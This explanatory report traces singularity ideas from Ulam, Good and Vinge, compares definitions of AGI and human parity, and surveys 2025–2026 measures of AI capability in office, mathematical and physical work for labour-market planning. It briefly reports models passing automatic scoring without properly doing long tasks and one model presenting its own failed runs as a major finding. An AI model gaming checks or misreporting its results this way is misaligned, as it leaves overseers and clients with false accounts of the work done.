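# Singularity scenarios in which machines match human capabilities, and their use in labour-market planning

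## What do people mean by a technological singularity, and by machines matching human capabilities?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast to foresee or control. The term dates from a conversation between mathematicians in the 1950s, and by 2026 the heads of some AI companies were using it to describe the present. Labour-market planners use a narrower version, the singularity scenario, in which, within the period a plan covers, machines become able to do nearly all the work people do. The scenario leaves open whether more dramatic changes follow.

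A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future that planners use to test a plan. Unlike a forecast, it need not describe a likely future. The scenario in which machines match human capabilities appeals to planners because training courses, pensions and payroll taxes all depend on most adults being able to sell their labour, and they may want to know how well these would work if most adults no longer could.

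### Where the word comes from

The term comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of some 25 years. In a single sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not make clear which of the two men described it that way, and it does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so if they meant the term technically, they had in mind something more erratic than accelerating growth.

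The idea of ultraintelligent machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

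Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with von Neumann's term "singularity" in a paper for a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) claimed that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. Progress would then be much faster, since it would include creating still more intelligent entities, and people would reach a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Besides AI, he suggested that large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

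Vinge recognised that he was using the word "singularity" differently from von Neumann, who seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He also expected trouble in the labour market before the singularity arrived, which readers tend to overlook. The symptoms he listed included the automation of higher and higher level jobs, a shrinking elite doing the truly productive work, and the eventual arrival of "true" technological unemployment.

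Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the singularity as a period, rather than a single moment, when technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that it permanently transforms human life. He attributes this to technology's general tendency to speed up its own development. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected people to merge with their machines, whereas Good had expected machines to surpass people.

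Kurzweil illustrated the word "singularity" with the function *y* = 1/*x*, which exceeds any limit as *x* approaches zero. He conceded that his own curves do not behave this way, because an exponential curve, however steep, has a finite value at every date. In his account, the rupture exists only for people who have not enhanced themselves and cannot keep up. He also thought it difficult, though not impossible, to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

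### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 people were conflating these claims, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group that supported his work, he separated three schools of thought, each with a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so anyone who expects the coming decades to bring as much change as the past ones will expect too little. The strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to date inventions in advance, AI included. Yudkowsky put Kurzweil here.
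- **Event horizon.** Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind. In the strong version the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can work out what a smarter mind will do without being as smart. Anyone who could tell where Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move next could play chess at Deep Blue's level. This is Vinge's school.
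- **Intelligence explosion.** Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. On the strong claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Yudkowsky listed Good and himself.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That prediction conflicts with the event-horizon school, which holds that the world after their arrival is unpredictable, and with the explosion school, which expects the regular pace not to hold.

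One of these ideas can hold while another fails. If computing power grew by the same percentage every year for a century while human engineers did all the designing, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion. If progress were flat for fifty years until one laboratory built a machine that was very good at designing machines, there would be an intelligence explosion with no accelerating trend before it. If a machine were cleverer than any person but unable to improve its own design, we would be unable to predict part of the future even without runaway self-improvement.

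An intelligence explosion would not necessarily make every prediction impossible. A weak chess player cannot guess Deep Blue's next move but can safely bet that it will win, and for many purposes the winner is what matters. Scenarios about wages in a world of very capable machines rely on coarse predictions like this. They would be pointless if the strong event-horizon claim were true and nothing beyond the singularity could be predicted.

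Yudkowsky's labels fit the people loosely, because Vinge's paper contains all three ideas. Vinge calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity in one place and the intellectual runaway its essence in another. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique that follows 2012 work by Eden and colleagues, gives a more practical check. A singularity hypothesis has to name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate and cause a break in human history. For Good the quantity is intelligence. For Kurzweil it is mostly the power of information technology, and in Ulam's sentence it is technology and ways of living in general.

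Recent announcements do poorly on this check. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture to economists and bankers at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund. His *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) used the word to mean scientific and technical progress too fast for people to keep up with easily. Clark quoted Vinge on discarding our models and then told his audience what to expect, so he can hardly have meant the strong form of Vinge's horizon.

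Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that by December Altman was placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity", and noted that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. That would explain how he could describe the singularity as already happening in July but still ahead in December.

The claim that machines will match people is weaker than the claim that there will be a singularity. It concerns a level of capability, while a singularity involves a rate of growth and a break in history. Engineers could get machines to that level through forty years of steady work, and the machines could then stay there. Vinge thought such a pause unlikely. He wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is little doubt that they can build something more intelligent soon after. Good's argument about machine design also suggests that progress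 would continue, but someone can reject that argument and still accept that machines will match people.

The order could also be reversed. A machine that excelled at AI research but couldn't do plumbing might be enough to start Good's loop, long before machines matched human capabilities generally. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that conducts all AI research and development without human input, and they allow that it may come before or after machines with general human-level ability.

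In labour-market documents, "singularity" often means only that machines match human capabilities, for a practical reason. A law firm's need for clerks depends on what machines can do and what they cost, not on whether they go on to redesign themselves.

### What it takes to match a person

Even the more modest claim, that machines match human capabilities, depends on choices, including which people to compare them with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine abilities into a total, so the phrase expresses a sociological comparison rather than a formal property of a machine. The objection seems right mathematically, but an employer can still make a useful comparison between the machine and the people she could actually hire.

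Researchers at Google DeepMind used percentiles to compare machines with people in their 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform the full range of tasks that people can. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the framework's thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The differences between these levels matter greatly for employment. A Competent machine would do no better than the median member of a profession, so a client who wanted the best surgeon or barrister would still hire a person.

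Other writers set different thresholds. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a sample definition from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or better than a human's. Another sample definition requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. AI could meet these two definitions many years apart.

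Some definitions of AGI count only non-physical work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes him and criticises this description for leaving out physical tasks such as moving about. The *Levels of AGI* framework has the same limit. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the framework's table, in which "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

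Hendrycks and colleagues give the most detailed of the working definitions. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the tests that psychologists give to people, they divide cognition into ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

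Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score can mislead. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could score 90% with that one zero and still have a kind of amnesia that would disqualify a human office clerk. They deliberately exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure mental rather than physical abilities. They also exclude specialised professional know-how, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A similar project, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), builds on the *Levels of AGI* framework with its own list of human cognitive abilities. It criticises earlier tests for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

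The last choice is whether cost matters. A machine that does an hour's bookkeeping flawlessly for $300 matches a bookkeeper in capability but is too expensive to replace one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore keep economics out of their definition of AGI. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI purely commercially, as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject such tests because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A profit test is no better for labour-market planning, because a product can earn large profits without doing anyone's job.

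This report distinguishes three terms. **Human parity** means that machines can do nearly all economically valuable work, cognitive and physical, at least as well as people. **Cognitive parity** is human parity limited to work that a person can do at a computer. Writers disagree about whether AGI includes physical tasks, so some would announce AGI at cognitive parity and others only at human parity. **Superintelligence** is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. None of these definitions takes account of what the machines cost, so human parity could arrive years before employers could profit from using them.

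### One job under several definitions

A hospital could have machines that write the notes, order the supplies, watch the monitors and diagnose patients at least as well as its nurses did, while people still wash patients, turn them in bed, dress wounds and put in drips. Whether those machines have matched the nurses depends on whether the definition of human capabilities includes physical work.

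| Definition | Does physical care count? | Does cost count? | Has nursing been matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: any cognitive task | No | No | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | No | No | Yes, if the machines equal the median nurse at the non-physical tasks |
| AGI in the sense of Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No | No verdict on jobs, but the missing hands do not lower the score |
| Cognitive parity | No | No | Only the part done at a computer |
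| Human parity | Yes | No | No |
| Replacement AI | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" in the table means only that the machines can do the part of nursing that the definition covers. The definitions concern machines in general, so one occupation cannot show whether any of them has been met. Human parity requires machines to do nearly all work, so in principle they could reach it while still being unable to do one occupation. But cleaners, carers and electricians also need to handle soft and awkward things safely in cluttered rooms all day, so machines that lack this skill are a long way from human parity.

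Thinking and handling overlap more than the table suggests. A nurse learns part of what she knows about a patient by touch and smell, from clammy skin, a tender abdomen or the odor of an infected wound. A machine without those senses can make the diagnosis only if someone collects the evidence for it, so a person still does some of the "cognitive" half of the job.

If a robot could also do the bedside work as well as any nurse, but cost ten times a nurse's wage, machines would have matched nursing by the standard of human parity but not by that of Replacement AI, and the hospital would keep hiring nurses. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define superintelligence by cognitive performance alone, so a superintelligence might reason better than every doctor in the hospital and still need a person to turn patients over in bed.

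A health ministry that bases its training places on "the arrival of AGI" could therefore be planning for quite different hospitals, depending on which meaning it has in mind. Under cognitive parity, it would want fewer people for administration and perhaps as many as ever for bedside care. It would have to ask whether to train nurses at all under human parity, with robots cheaper than staff.

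## Can machines match people at all work, and how close are they now?

Nobody has proved that machines can do all human work, or that they can't. The arguments that they can are stronger, but they don't establish how hard it will be to build such machines. Measurements from late 2026 are harder to interpret, because the best AI models have helped prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than a century, but still fail most freelance projects by a paying client's standard.

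### Is it possible in principle?

The argument that machines could match people at all work starts from the brain, a physical object that does the thinking part of that work. It runs on about 20 watts and contains a finite number of cells, which exchange signals at a finite rate. Unless some of those cells do something that no computer can imitate, a large enough computer with the right program could do what a brain does. This leaves open how large the computer must be and whether anyone can find the program.

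In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave his estimates in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. One of his methods was to count signals. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

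Carlsmith also checked this by scaling up from the computing needed to imitate parts of the nervous system that scientists understand fairly well, such as the retina. Another check used a limit from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10%.

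One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. On Carlsmith's central estimate, adequate hardware has existed for years, but the top of his range would require about a million such chips. He noted that his figures assume the right software, which might be very hard to create.

If engineers never work out how to write a program that matches human abilities, they could try to copy the brain instead. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the images into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer. Biologists mapped the 302 nerve cells of a small roundworm in 1986, and in 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the roughly 139,000 in an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as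 many. A wiring map also lacks much that a working copy would need, such as the strength of each connection and how it changes with experience. Emulation is therefore more useful as an argument that a program with human abilities can exist than as a plan for producing one.

A third argument comes from the record of learning systems. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the computing power used to train it increases. The error was proportional to computing power to the power of about −0.05, so a tenfold increase cut it by about 11%. Models trained to predict text also learned to translate, write programs and pass exams. But the law describes error on text, and nobody has a similar law for the amount of computing power at which a particular skill appears. The law also gives no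 reason to expect skills that text barely records, such as finding a vein.

### Objections

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think no program could let a machine match human intelligence. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system made up of the brain and body in their surroundings. Such a system has no fixed boundary and the way its parts interact keeps changing, so its past behaviour does not represent its future behaviour. Computers can only run mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can write an adequate model of such a system.

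Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that nobody can predict a brain, but an engineer who wants a machine to draft contracts doesn't have to predict what a particular lawyer would write. The contracts need to be good, and many different ones would do. People also cope with markets and conversations that they cannot model exactly. Landgrebe and Smith foresaw part of this reply and argued that conversation is a complex system that machines will not master. The fluency of chatbots since 2022 counts against their argument, since language was one of their main test cases. They can still answer that fluency isn't mastery, but they would then need to explain which jobs machines cannot do without mastery.

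The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues raise a different objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human-like machines may be possible in principle, but claim to prove that nobody can make one by machine learning in practice. They imagine an engineer who has perfect samples of human behaviour and can use any learning method. She has to find a program under a fixed size whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than random choice would be. The proof shows that any efficient way of doing this would also solve a class of problems that most computer scientists believe cannot be solved efficiently. As situations grew more complicated, the resources she needed would quickly exceed anything available.

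Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. Roughly, a learner that must cope with every possible pattern faces a hopeless task because some patterns conceal a hard puzzle, but human behaviour is a single, fairly regular pattern. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for the built-in biases of particular learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others. The bar in the theorem is also very low, and chatbots already pick suitable replies far more often than chance. This doesn't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but it suggests that a good deal of paid work is feasible for machines to learn.

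The oldest objection is that some work depends on tacit, bodily skill. Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A carpenter, for example, cannot write down how hard to press a chisel. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that such skill comes from having a body and living among other people, and that no set of rules captures it. He was largely right about the hand-written programs of the time. But learning systems pick up regularities from examples, so nobody has to state the rules, and engineers can give a machine arms and sensors. The remaining difficulty is practical, because examples of manual work are scarce. The internet holds trillions of words but almost no recordings of what a chisel feels like, so robots, or people guiding them, have to collect those examples slowly.

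None of these objections rules out human parity, but they are reasons to expect it later for some kinds of work than for others. The measurements are consistent with this.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the most widely quoted measurement, which compares machines with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent (a model equipped with tools and left to work on its own) six times on each of the same tasks.

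Agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's "50% time horizon". It measures how difficult a task the model can manage. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

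A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

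Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

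METR's tests were overdue for longer tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite METR adopted in January, take a person eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

How much the exact figure matters depends on how reliable a worker has to be. For early 2026, METR estimated the best public models' horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a β of about 0.67, a shallow curve. If the curve held for much shorter tasks, the same models would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 45 seconds. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, so the 45-second figure only illustrates the curve's shape. Still,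 a payroll office can't use a clerk who gets only half the payslips right, which is the success rate used for the headline horizon.

Statisticians have found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long human testers need, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical workers. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks, which METR's public data cannot rule out.

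Another problem with treating equal multiples as equal progress is that some are easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks do get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This helps explain some of the early growth on the famous chart, but not the growth since, which has been in the range where longer tasks are harder.

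In the results Metavert describes, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had passed the automatic scoring without properly doing the work.

METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate an eight-hour working day. Its testers start each task as a new contractor would, without an employee's knowledge of the project and the people. Its tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve dealing with others and meeting standards that no computer can score. Agents did worse when METR made tasks messier, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

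The November update included some tasks of this vaguer kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside the AI companies show a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own use of AI with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. These ratios are rough, because tasks in a company's records differ from tasks in METR's suite. But even if they are several times too large, someone who reads the chart as a measure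 of office work will badly overestimate what the models can do.

### Tests built from paid work

Other researchers test machines on work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the machine's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human in just under half the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for its GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

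The Remote Labor Index gives a very different picture from the 83% figure, which at face value would mean that machines had matched people in much of office work by the spring of 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI.

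Human judges compare each result with what the paid professional delivered and ask whether a client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the machine's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives 16.1%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the figure has probably risen.

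The testers gave the agents a lot of help. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. A client would pay $200 for the median project, so even some of the successes might not have saved much money.

Several failures would be hard to spot from a screenshot. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good because it came from an image generator, but the 3D model was a crude, malformed block. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, tuned to agree with people on older models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while the human judges gave it 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but the size of its error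 on GPT-5.5 is a reason for caution about success rates from other tests in which an AI grades another AI's professional work.

The gap between 83% and 15.8% comes largely from differences in the tasks. GDPval tasks come with background information and mostly require a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require the machine to operate design software and spot faults in the result. They are also graded all-or-nothing, so a ring design with clumsy prongs fails however good the rest is. Both tests leave out a large part of ordinary employment, such as finding out what a client wants and changing course when the client's wishes change. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that machines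 could take over a whole profession.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to real employment by trying to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 of its tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that work scoring 65% has failed the task and that a manager would send it back.

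The mistakes might embarrass a careful junior researcher. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports Epoch's November tests of newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

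The zero slightly understates what machines can do, because Epoch drops tasks that they have mastered, and a test built this way will always show them failing. For example, Epoch removed a task on making basic charts after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

A model can average 82% and still have a pass rate of zero. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 about 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement it would do so 54% of the time, and at 99.5% about 90% of the time. Real mistakes come in clusters, so the true figures would differ, but as quality improves, models should still fail most whole tasks for a long while and then become able to complete many of them within a short period. The Remote Labor Index may be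 entering that period of rapid gains.

Harder office tests show the same split between partial and complete success. AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks, with the facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 had the best average score but met every requirement on just 3% of the tasks, and no model met even half the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks. On GDPx, which covers 11 lucrative fields including chip design, law and quantitative trading, the best model scored 12% in November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

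### Mathematics

The results in mathematics are very different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professional mathematicians wrote to be difficult even for specialists, and had already helped solve problems that had been open for years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and a computer has checked every step. *Understanding AI* covered it under the headline "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem".

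In the same month that Claude helped settle the most famous problem in mathematics, the best public Claude model could not do any of Epoch's tasks to an employee's standard.

### Physical work

Human parity also includes manual work, where machines are further behind. They do best in surroundings arranged to suit them. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts into a welding fixture. The work is useful, but it consists of one movement, with the same parts arriving in the same place every time.

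Outside such settings, the clearest success is driving. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven on public roads with nobody at the wheel. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Roads are full of surprises, so this is evidence that machines can work in unpredictable settings. But Waymo maps its service areas in advance, and driving does not involve the constant physical contact with people or objects that care work and plumbing require.

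In *π0.5* (2025), researchers at Physical Intelligence put two-armed robots on wheels into homes that were not in their training data and told them to put dishes in the sink or tidy a bedroom. The robots often succeeded, which earlier systems rarely did in an unfamiliar house, but they repeatedly failed with unfamiliar drawer handles and hard-to-open cupboards. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, organised by Stanford researchers, teams trained a simulated robot to do 50 household chores. The winning entry earned about 26% of the available credit.

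Companies are already selling home robots that cannot do every chore on their own. When 1X opened orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it planned to have staff control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned, so people would still do some of the housework.

All these results date from 2025. Robots improved quickly that year and are probably better now. But earning a quarter of the credit for simulated chores is still far from being able to turn a frail patient over in bed, and a robot's mistakes can do physical damage, unlike a bad draft.

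### Why capability is uneven, and what that does to the idea of parity

This is partly because developers can train a model most intensively on tasks where a computer can check its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and its developers strengthen whatever led to success. Software can test a program or verify a proof line by line, so a model can practise millions of times without anyone reading the results. Nobody can check the choice of a research question this way, because it may take years to find out whether the question was a good one. Manual work is also hard to check automatically, and robots have to practise in real time unless their makers can simulate the task well enough.

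A model can lead in one skill and trail in a closely related one. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on release in Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record of 170 on the mathematics part but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

The time a job takes a person also doesn't reliably predict whether a machine can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Within minutes, models finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore declined to calculate time horizons for its projects. Even if METR's line is accurate for software, extending it to a working lifetime may not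 show when machines will match people in the rest of the economy.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, calls the present state "jagged AGI". He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. He asked it to rebuild a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, with research and annotation that he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he complained, but it had identified none of them itself.

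His definition is close to cognitive parity but uses the weaker "most" instead of "nearly all". He excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and acknowledges that this rules out most actual jobs.

Some of the gaps are closing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories, and an employee who never learns from experience is of limited use. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou tested whether models get better at a board game over ten playthroughs. Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 were the first to improve substantially. Models are also getting better at using ordinary office software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and takes about half as long per task as its predecessor.

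If machines catch up with people on different tasks at different times, the date of parity depends on how much of the work they must match. In a list of every paid task in the economy, ordered by the year machines first match people at it, proving theorems and writing routine code would be near the top and bathing a confused patient near the bottom. If parity means matching people at nearly all of this work, someone who takes "nearly all" to mean 90% could date it many years earlier than someone who insists on 99%, even if they agree about every entry. An average score cannot show whether machines have reached parity, because a machine can raise its average by becoming still better at mathematics without matching people at any new task.

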